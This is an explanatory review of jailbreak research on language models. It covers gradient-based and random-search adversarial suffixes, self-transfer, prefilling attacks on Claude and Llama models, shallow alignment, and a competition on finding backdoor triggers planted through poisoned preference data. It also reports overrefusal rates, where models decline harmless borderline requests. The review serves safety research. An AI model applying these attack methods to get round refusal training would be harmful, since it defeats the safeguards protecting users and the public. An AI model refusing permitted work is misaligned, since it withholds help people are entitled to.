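# Simple adaptive and reformulation jailbreaks, and what they show about refusal training in language models

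## Refusal training and how jailbreaks test it

Refusal training is the fine-tuning that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. A jailbreak is an input or manipulation that gets the model to comply anyway. Users wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, often as elaborate role play, and shared them online soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In 2024 researchers found that much simpler methods worked: a string of tokens found by trial and error, a few words of agreement fixed at the start of the model's answer, a request rephrased in the past tense, or an ordinary question on a related subject. Each successful jailbreak reveals a kind of input that the training failed to cover.

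At EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) described both the token search and the fixed opening, which they call prefilling, in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested the change of tense in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. Nicolas Flammarion heads EPFL's Theory of Machine Learning Laboratory, where Maksym Andriushchenko took his doctorate in 2024. After both papers, Andriushchenko moved to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany on 1 September 2025 (Tübingen AI Center, *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*), and he now leads a research group on AI safety and alignment. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), all at Google DeepMind, carried out the study of related questions in *Does Safety Training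 of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model produces its response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model takes in all the text so far (the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever part of the answer already exists) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

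p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

If, for example, a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, the log-probability, because it turns the product into a sum: −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02. The closer a log-probability is to zero, the more likely the token.

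For a language model, a refusal is just a likely sequence of tokens that tends to open with words like "I cannot". Each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so an answer that begins with agreement will probably go on agreeing. This is a serious weakness if safety training has mainly changed the first few tokens of the response, a condition the later literature calls shallow alignment.

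A model fresh from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has learned only to continue text, and it will continue a harmful request much as it would a harmless one. Developers change this by fine-tuning the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, people write requests together with the answers they want, and training raises the probability of those answers. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes this process for a widely used family of models. Annotators invented prompts that they thought would draw an unsafe answer, then wrote a safe answer to each. They varied both the subject (theft, self-harm, unqualified medical advice) and the style (misspelling, metaphor, role play, false premises, languages other than English). After only a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta's team switched to preference feedback because the model's own safe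 answers were by then often more detailed than the annotators'.

Preference feedback usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to build InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People compare several answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A lead of 2 points then means an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which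 the reward model is accurate. For Llama 2, annotators picked the safest answer to prompts designed to provoke unsafe ones, and Meta trained a separate reward model on those choices.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can pursue the same objective by training on the pairs of answers directly. With A the preferred answer, B the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, training minimizes

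−log σ( β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where β sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. At the outset both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that A is a refusal, B a harmful answer and β is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.41. The effect is to make the refusal likelier and the harmful answer less likely, relative to the starting point.

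All of these methods train the model on a limited set of requests, so its response to any other request depends on generalization. No set can include every wording. A ten-word request with three interchangeable choices for each word has 59,049 versions, even without changes to its grammar, language or spelling. Andriushchenko and Flammarion likewise note that developers supply a few examples of each harmful behavior and rely on the model to generalize from them. The training sets are small compared with the range of possible requests. Meta had roughly 100,000 safety samples for Llama 2's preference training, compared with about 900,000 for helpfulness. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used 1,000 prompts for supervised training and 2,000 harmful prompts for reinforcement learning.

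Refusals carry over to many wordings that the training never included, but they can also extend to harmless requests, a fault known as overrefusal. When Meta's team raised the share of safety data, the model overrefused more often. Overrefusal stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but was much more common on 210 borderline prompts that only looked dangerous, such as a request for the recipe of a sweet called Christmas Crack. A developer therefore can't make a model safe by having it refuse whatever resembles a harmful request, because it would refuse harmless requests too.

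### What counts as a jailbreak

Both EPFL papers use one formal definition. Treat the model as a function LLM that turns one sequence of tokens into another. Let R be a harmful request, and let JUDGE be a function that looks at an answer together with R and returns YES or NO. The attacker's task is then to

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), R) = YES.

R is the request the model should refuse, and it stays fixed. P is the prompt the attacker sends, which may be R itself, R with something appended, or a different question. The judge checks the answer against R, not P, so a prompt fails if it only gets the model to talk about something else. P need not be short or readable. Prefilling fits the definition awkwardly because the attacker also writes the beginning of the answer. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) defines jailbreaking in almost the same way and did not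 allow prefilling in its benchmark.

The judge may be a person, a rule that checks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model. Andriushchenko and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as success. Other judges can rate the same answers quite differently.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one permitted attempt yields an answer judged harmful. This rate means little unless the number of attempts is also reported, because more attempts give an attack more chances to succeed. If each attempt on some request had an independent 5% chance of working, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 64% of the time.

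How an attacker can search for P depends on what the attacker can see. Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it privately, see every probability, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. Meta and Google publish the weights of their Llama and Gemma models. OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, but at the time of the EPFL tests its programming interface returned log-probabilities along with the text. Anthropic's interface for the Claude models returned only text, though it let users prefill the answer. Researchers call access to the weights white-box access, and access to only the model's replies black-box access. An attacker who sees only text can still try a prompt that worked on another model, which is called a transfer attack.

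### The two test sets

Most of the figures from the 2024 papers are based on one of two lists of harmful requests. The older is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced with 500 harmful instructions in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, counted 520 entries and found that more than 11% were almost exact copies of others; at a slightly looser threshold, more than 45% were near-identical. Because of such duplicates, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, selected 50 requests, which *Tree of Attacks* (2023) describes as covering 32 categories. The EPFL suffix and prefilling results use these 50.

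JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviors, ten in each of ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues took 18 of them from AdvBench and 27 from two related collections, wrote the rest, and made sure that each was distinct and that a model could carry it out in text. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion co-authored the benchmark. The past-tense experiments use this list.

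It comes with 100 harmless requests on matching topics. For instance, a request to plan a fake charity is matched with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests help identify models that look safe because they refuse too much. Without any added defense, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, while the open model Vicuna refused 9%.

Golchin and Wetter raise a second objection to AdvBench, which also applies to HarmBench, one of the collections that JailbreakBench drew on. The requests rely on words with openly criminal or sensitive meanings, which someone who really meant harm would rarely use. A model could learn to refuse requests because they contain such words, and would then score very well on the direct requests but poorly on any rewording that left the words out.

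### Where the research stood in 2023

Much of the later work starts from an explanation in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argued that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. One such prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. On 32 harmful requests, this worked against GPT-4 22% of the time. With a plain greeting instead of the phrase of agreement, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for the requests alone.

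The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, which encodes text as an unreadable string of characters. In one version of the attack, GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable in a way that its safety training did not cover, so Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem.

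Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods. For every one of the 32 requests, which came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial testing, at least one method worked on GPT-4 and at least one on Claude v1.3. This is strong evidence that the refusals were brittle, but weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation, since they could not inspect either model's training data and had to infer what it lacked. Later work still uses this explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion classify the past-tense attack as mismatched generalization, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds its experiments on the idea.

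Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to the harmful request. It optimizes the suffix so that the model is likely to begin its response with an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, by minimizing the negative log-probability of that sentence. At each step, GCG computes the gradient for every position in the suffix and uses it to list promising replacement tokens. It then tests a random batch of 512 single-token swaps from those lists and keeps the best one, repeating this for 500 steps in the standard setting. The resulting suffix usually reads as gibberish.

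GCG succeeded on 99% of the AdvBench behaviors tested on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, and on 56% for Llama-2-Chat at the same size, when it optimized a separate suffix for each request. A single suffix optimized on 25 behaviors at once worked on 84% of new behaviors for Llama-2-Chat. Suffixes optimized on open models also transferred to closed ones. When a request counted as broken if any of several suffixes worked, the success rate was 87% on GPT-3.5, 47% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2.

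GCG's success rates were lower on JailbreakBench, where Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues measured 3% on the same Llama-2 model and 4% on GPT-4. They attributed the drop mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. GCG also needed about 256,000 queries per request, and its gibberish was easy to detect. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability cut its success on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. The search also required gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights, so an attacker could not optimize a suffix directly against a closed model.

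## Searching for a suffix that makes a model agree

Andriushchenko and colleagues showed that trial and error can replace GCG's gradients. Their attack puts a harmful request into a fixed prompt and adds a short suffix. It then changes the suffix at random, keeping each change that makes the model more likely to open its answer with a word of agreement. The search requires only the log-probability of that word, so the researchers could run it on GPT-4 Turbo itself instead of relying on a suffix found on another model.

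### The template and the search

The fixed prompt, or template, contains rules about how to answer, then the request, then the suffix. The rules instruct the model to begin with a set sentence of agreement, so the template is an example of what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, tuned them one at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used the same rules for every request. Without a suffix, the template succeeded on all 50 AdvBench requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. It also succeeded on 90% of them on Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and all of them on Nvidia's Nemotron-4-340B, two open models whose developers had probably done little to train them against jailbreaks. The Llama-2 models refused every time.

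For the models that still refuse, the attacker searches for a suffix. Let s stand for the suffix, and let f(s) be the log-probability that the model gives to an agreeing first word ("Sure" in most of the experiments) when the prompt contains s. The search then goes as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 25 tokens and record f(s).
2. Pick a random position in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens there with random ones. Call the result s′.
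3. Run the model on the prompt with s′. If f(s′) is higher than f(s), keep s′. Otherwise go back to s.
4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or 10,000 iterations have passed.

If a run fails, the attacker can restart up to 10 times, though one run was usually enough. The researchers also tried other words of agreement as the target and saw no improvement.

The numbers in the following example are invented. A log-probability of x means a probability of e^x, so a log-probability of −7.0 is a probability of about 0.09%.

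| Try | Tokens replaced | Log-probability of the agreeing word | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | −7.0 | 0.09% | |
| 1 | 9 and 10 | −7.6 | 0.05% | discard |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | −5.2 | 0.55% | keep |
| 3 | 17 and 18 | −5.3 | 0.50% | discard |
| 4 | 21 to 23 | −2.9 | 5.5% | keep |

After four tries, the agreeing word is about 60 times as likely as at the start, but the model would still refuse nearly every time. Someone who saw only the text would probably have read five refusals in a row, with no sign that tries 2 and 4 had helped. The log-probability shows this progress, so the search can build on it. After a few hundred more tries, it might reach −0.4, a probability of 67%.

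This is also why the attacker can use log-probabilities instead of gradients. Without a gradient to shortlist promising tokens, the attacker has to test replacements at random, and most of the tests fail. But each test only requires running the model once, which takes less memory than computing a gradient. The search is limited to 10 runs of 10,000 iterations, or 100,000 queries per request, less than half as many as GCG uses. Random search dates from the 1960s, and Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion had already used it to fool image classifiers.

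### Why one word can decide the answer

The search can ignore the rest of the answer because an agreeing start tends to carry through. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model completes a harmful answer 90% of the time if the answer opens with agreement and 1% of the time if it opens in any other way. While the agreeing word has a probability of 0.2%, the model complies about 1.2% of the time:

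0.002 × 0.90 + 0.998 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012

If the search raises the word's probability to 60%, compliance rises to about 54%:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.544

Nothing else about the model has changed. The effect is even sharper if the software always picks the most likely token, because the agreeing word then only has to become more likely than the most likely refusing word. The 90% is the key assumption in this example, and whether it holds for real models depends on how far into the answer their safety training reaches.

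Andriushchenko and colleagues tested suffixes of different lengths on Gemma-7B, running 1,000 iterations for each length. About 25 tokens worked best. Longer suffixes gave the search more tokens to adjust, but made the agreeing word less likely on average. The success rate was lowest at 60 tokens, although the log-probability of the agreeing word was not the lowest there. The model would agree and then answer some unrelated request. A long run of random tokens can apparently distract the model from the question, which makes its first word a poor guide to the rest of the response.

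### Starting from a suffix that already works

Random search depends heavily on where it starts. From a bad suffix, thousands of random changes may make little progress. The researchers therefore ran the search on an easier harmful request first, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for a harder one. They call this self-transfer because the suffix moves between requests on the same model rather than from one model to another.

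Suppose that on a hard request the agreeing word starts at a log-probability of −12, or 0.0006%. With a suffix borrowed from an easy request, it might start at −3, or 5%, so the search only has to adapt the suffix to the new request. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a suffix made for a single request often worked on others unchanged.

The same suffix can undo a model's refusals of different requests, which would be surprising if each refusal rested on an understanding of the particular harm. The suffix seems to act on something that many refusals share, perhaps just the model's tendency to open with a refusing phrase.

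Self-transfer also made the attack fast. On Llama-3-Instruct-8B, 4,000 iterations took 20.9 minutes on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor. With a borrowed starting suffix, most requests needed fewer than 200 iterations, or about a minute at that speed, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. The whole experiment took no more than a few hours.

The success rates below are for the 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as judge. A dash marks a combination that Andriushchenko and colleagues did not report.

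| Model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-3-Instruct-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |

The paper's text gives 48% for random search on Llama-2-Chat-7B, but both of its tables give 50%. The difference is one request out of 50 and does not affect the argument.

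The Llama results are the most striking because the researchers ran those models with Meta's own safety prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content that makes them harder to jailbreak. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the search alone worked for half of the requests, and adding self-transfer made it work for all of them. The search alone was enough for the newer Llama-3-Instruct-8B. The full attack reached 100% on Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the larger models were no safer. Suffixes found for one size worked to some extent on the others, but repeating the procedure for each size gave the best results.

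The template's contribution is harder to measure. Alone, it achieved nothing on the Llama models, but it may still have made the agreeing word likely enough for the search to make progress. The researchers reported no run of the search without a template, so we can't tell from their figures. They did try a different template on Llama-2-Chat-7B, and the full attack then reached a 76% success rate, so the wording around the suffix matters.

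Earlier attacks had done worse on Llama-2-Chat-7B. GCG had reached 54%, about the same as random search without self-transfer. The best previous result was 92%, from Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, in which another language model rewrites the request. That method needed ten restarts and reached only 46% with one, whereas random search with self-transfer reached 100% with one. Counting restarts somewhat overstates the advantage of random search, since a single restart can contain thousands of queries to the model.

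### Searching with noisy numbers

GPT-4 Turbo was harder to attack mainly because of OpenAI's interface rather than the model's safety training. The interface returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the agreeing word was not among them, the search had no value to improve. However, a well-chosen prompt was often enough to bring the word into the top 20.

Noise in the log-probabilities was a bigger problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with the random seed fixed and the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, set to zero. The first token's log-probabilities still varied between replies.

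Noise is especially harmful to a search that keeps whichever suffix scores highest. Suppose the current suffix has a true log-probability of −4.0 but was measured at −3.7. The next suffix is better, with a true value of −3.8, and the interface returns exactly that. The search discards it because −3.8 is lower than −3.7. The search will also sometimes keep a worse suffix because it was measured too high, and later suffixes then have to beat that inflated score.

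Even so, the full attack succeeded on 48 of the 50 requests (96%), up from 28% with the template alone. The highest earlier figure for GPT-4 Turbo was 59%, but with a different set of requests and a different judge. The researchers did not report results for the search without self-transfer on this model, so the 68-point gain can only be attributed to the two together. The noise slowed the attack but did not stop it, so it is not a reliable defense.

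### Finding planted triggers

The three researchers used the same search to win a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. The organizers had fine-tuned five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, but had tampered with 25% of the preference data for each, adding a secret string to the prompt and marking the harmful answer as the better one. Each model then refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained its secret string. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made it comply with any harmful request. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores, and the entry with the lowest total won.

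Here the search minimized the average reward over a batch of requests instead of using the log-probability of an agreeing word as its objective. The procedure was otherwise the same, but it would have been hopeless unaided, because a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens makes about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings.

The EPFL team narrowed the set of possible tokens by comparing the five models with one another. A language model represents each token by a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama-2-7B, and all five models had started from the same vectors. The tokens of a secret string appeared unusually often in one model's tampered training data, so their vectors should have changed more in that model than in the others. For each pair of models, the team listed the 1,000 tokens whose vectors differed most, then kept for each model only the tokens that appeared on all four of its lists.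 This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 920 million strings of five tokens, few enough for random search to make progress.

Two of the models refused most requests in nearly identical words, so for these the team also used gradients to pick out tokens likely to suppress that refusal. Their winning total was −33.4, compared with −29.7 for the runner-up, 12.0 with no trigger, and −37.7 for the strings that the organizers had planted. The gradients helped but did not decide the result. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the entries again, replacing their own with a version that used only random search, and it still came first with −30.2, compared with −29.2 for the next best entry.

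On one of the two models where the team used gradients, their string drew more harmful answers than the planted trigger did and shared no tokens with it. Removing the known trigger would therefore not have made that model safe. Rando and colleagues point out that the team's way of narrowing the search would seldom be available in practice, because a developer who suspects tampering is unlikely to have several closely related models to compare.

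### Who still exposes log-probabilities

OpenAI began offering log-probabilities for its chat models only in December 2023, a few months before the attack on GPT-4 Turbo. Two earlier attacks had extracted probabilities through a setting that let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. OpenAI had already changed that setting so that it no longer affected the returned log-probabilities, and Andriushchenko and colleagues report that both attacks stopped working.

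By late 2026 the large providers had withdrawn log-probabilities from many of their newer models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September as its most capable model to date, does not support them, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). According to OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove log-probabilities from their requests unless they turn off reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before it answers. They can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so those three may still support log-probabilities when reasoning is off.

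Developers reported uneven access to log-probabilities in the previous generation of models. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* noted that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered them since o1-preview, the first of them. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer who had turned reasoning off could get the top 20 log-probabilities from GPT-5.4 but had trouble with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

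Google's policy changed faster. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, as a way to see why a model had chosen one word over another. Developers later found that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had stopped returning them. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*) and was told that the change was intended and applied to the Gemini 3 series. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities for J_Kvt, but a developer in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on Gemini 2.5 as well.

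Security may not have been the motive. The forum reply gave no reason, and OpenAI's guide lists log-probabilities with temperature and other ordinary settings that developers can't use when reasoning is on. Either way, an attacker can't run the 2024 search directly on a model that returns only text. The attacker could in principle estimate the probability of the agreeing word by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the word appears. But a word with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 replies, and the search needs a new estimate for every change it tries. Reasoning also makes the search harder, because the suffix has to influence the first word of the answer through all the text that the model writes before it.

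None of this protects open models, and search methods for them have kept improving. In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent built on Claude started from 33 existing suffix-search algorithms and devised new ones. One test targeted a safeguard model, which screens requests before they reach the main model. With 30-token suffixes and a fixed computing budget, the agent's best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47.5% for I-GCG, a descendant of GCG. The older methods fitted their training examples almost perfectly but generalized less well to new ones.

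Attackers also use open models to develop transfer attacks on closed ones. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) optimizes suffixes on an open model, Llama-2-7B-Chat or Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, using 20 harmful requests. It starts new searches from suffixes that earlier runs produced, much as self-transfer does, and chooses one final suffix before testing it on seven other models, two of them closed.

Such suffixes transfer unpredictably to other models. Andriushchenko and colleagues took a suffix they had optimized on GPT-4 and tried it on the Claude models. On Claude 3 Sonnet, adding the suffix to the template raised the success rate of a single attempt from 2% to 86%. On Claude 3 Opus, from the same family, it failed on every request even after 100 attempts.

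## Prefilling and how deep refusal goes

The suffix from GPT-4 failed on Claude 3 Opus, but the model complied with all 50 AdvBench requests when Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote the first words of its answer themselves. This method, called prefilling, requires no search and no access to the model's output probabilities.

Normally a model draws the first token of its answer from the probabilities p( · | request). With prefilling, someone else fixes the first k tokens, and generation starts at token k+1:

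token k+1 ~ p( · | request, fixed tokens 1 to k)

The sign ~ means "drawn from". The fixed tokens affect the rest of the answer exactly as they would if the model had generated them.

Prefilling has ordinary uses. A developer who wants a list of cities in a machine-readable format can fix an opening bracket as the first token (so k = 1), and the model will start with the list instead of a polite sentence. *Prefill Claude's response*, a page from Anthropic's earlier documentation, recommended prefilling to control an answer's format and to keep Claude in character during role play.

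Prefilling spares an attacker the hardest part of the suffix search, which is getting the model to open with agreement. In the previous section's invented example, the search achieved this 60% of the time, and compliance rose to 54%. Prefilling achieves it every time, so compliance rises to 90%.

### Results on the Claude models

The EPFL researchers tested six Claude models: 2.0, 2.1, 3 Haiku, 3 Sonnet, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet. They combined prefilling with their usual template, which they split between the system prompt and the user's message. The attack success rate was 100% on all six. The best earlier result on Claude 2.0 was 61%, on a different selection of AdvBench requests.

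The 100% attack success rate for Claude 2.1 is less reliable than the others. Reaching it took up to 100 attempts per request, compared with at most 10 for Claude 2.0. The researchers also read the answers and found that GPT-4, as judge, had wrongly counted several from this model as successes. The true rate was therefore probably below 100%, though the model was still far from safe.

### A refusal in the first few tokens

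Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that a few words have so much influence because alignment in current models is shallow and mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. Their evidence comes from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which Meta and Google published in both a base version, with only pretraining, and a safety-trained chat version.

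Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". Qi and colleagues then prefilled such openings on the base models, which had not been trained to refuse. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, 14.4% with "I apologize", and 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the share fell from 85.4% to 14.1% and then to 1.0%, below the 2.1% for the Gemma chat model without a prefill.

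These base models had no safety training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfill it. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe merely by making it likely to open with a refusal, because the model has already learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it has begun.

That such a shortcut exists doesn't prove that real training takes it. To find out, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the 330 requests, then compared the chat model with the base model at each token of those answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the chat model's probability for a token and q the base model's, the divergence at one position is the sum of

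p × log(p/q)

over all tokens in the vocabulary. It is zero where the two models agree. For a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that there are only two possible tokens, a refusing one and a complying one. At the start of the answer, the chat model gives the refusing token 95% and the base model gives it 10%, so the divergence is about 2.0. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the figures are 12% and 10%, and the divergence is about 0.002. The real curves had this general shape: for both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

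Qi and colleagues tested this consequence directly by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. The model almost never complied without a prefill, but it gave a harmful answer 42% of the time after five tokens, 52% after ten, 56% after twenty and 57% after forty. The steep rise over the first five tokens supports the argument, and since these tests used no template, they isolate the effect of the prefill better than the Claude results do. But the rate levelled off well below 100%, counting only continuations that got the judge's top score for harm. Either the training had some effect deeper in the answer or the model wrote poor continuations.

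Fine-tuning experiments give more causal evidence that refusal depends largely on the first few tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and changed its probabilities most at those first few tokens. Qi and colleagues then repeated this kind of attack with a modified loss that kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and left later tokens much freer to change. The rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning was 4.6% with the modified loss, compared with 88.9% with the standard loss.

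### Why training permits the shortcut

The probability of a harmful answer that begins with the token h₁ can be split into two factors:

p(harmful answer | request) = p(h₁ | request) × p(rest | request, h₁)

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. Because the product is 0, the model never gives this answer in normal use and would appear perfectly safe in a test with direct requests. But anyone who prefills h₁ is certain to get the rest of the answer.

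The usual training methods don't penalize this outcome. People who write answers for supervised fine-tuning don't give harmful instructions for two sentences and then refuse, so the model never sees an example of switching to a refusal partway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model generates itself. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it generates almost no harmful openings for training to correct. If one answer in 10,000 had a harmful opening, a run that sampled 2,000 answers to harmful requests would have only an 18% chance of including any.

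The direct preference optimization loss leaves the same gap, because it depends only on the total log-probability of each answer. For a 50-token harmful answer, lowering the first token's log-probability by 10 reduces the loss as much as lowering every token's by 0.2. But a model in which only the first token's log-probability was lowered is far easier to jailbreak by prefilling.

### What happens inside the model

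Prefilled models seem to comply with harmful requests even while they still represent those requests as harmful. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on four small open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe was trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the prompt, scoring them from 0 to 1. Under a short agreeing prefill, the models complied with at least 95% of harmful requests, yet the probe's average score for those requests was between 0.91 and 0.98. On the smallest model, the average score was 0.975 for requests it complied with under the prefill, 0.966 for the same requests when it refused them without the prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

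Part of this result follows from how the models work. A language model computes its activations for the prompt before any token of the answer exists, and later tokens can't change them, so the prefill could not have altered the activations that the probe read. Kwon acknowledges this. The experiment does show that the models represented these requests as strongly harmful and complied anyway. A failure to recognize harm therefore can't explain why prefilling works on these models, though it may explain why jailbreaks that reword the request work.

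The harm signal still has some influence when the prefill is weak. Kwon prefilled a noncommittal opening for 70 harmful requests, which led to 41 refusals and 29 compliant answers. Refusal was more likely when the harm signal was stronger, although the relationship was moderate and the sample small. A strong prefill appears to override this signal.

To find out where that happens, Kwon added the activation pattern associated with harm back into the model at different points in the response, which consisted of the prefill and 18 generated tokens. Adding it throughout the response restored refusal on 41% of the requests, and adding it to the first half alone restored refusal on 42%. Adding it to the second half alone restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone did so on 9%. Refusal in these models seems to depend on a stretch of early tokens,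 not just the first one.

In the most informative experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the generated answer to the prefilled words. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In the safety-trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. In the base version of that model, which has no refusal training, it fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

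A prefill therefore affects a model that never learned to refuse as strongly as it affects a safety-trained one. It works mainly because language models continue what they have begun, and there is little sign that it switches off a special safety mechanism. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the safety-trained model shifted about eight times as much probability toward refusing words as the base model did, but this effect of the training was small compared with the prefill's general effect.

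This fits the account of shallow alignment well. If training barely changes the later tokens, a model that gets past the opening of its response should behave like a base model, and it does. But the evidence is limited to small models. Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two of them, and the same prefill was weaker on the safety-trained Qwen2.5-7B, which still refused 24% of the time. Nobody has repeated the attention experiment on a model near the frontier.

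### Training a model to turn back

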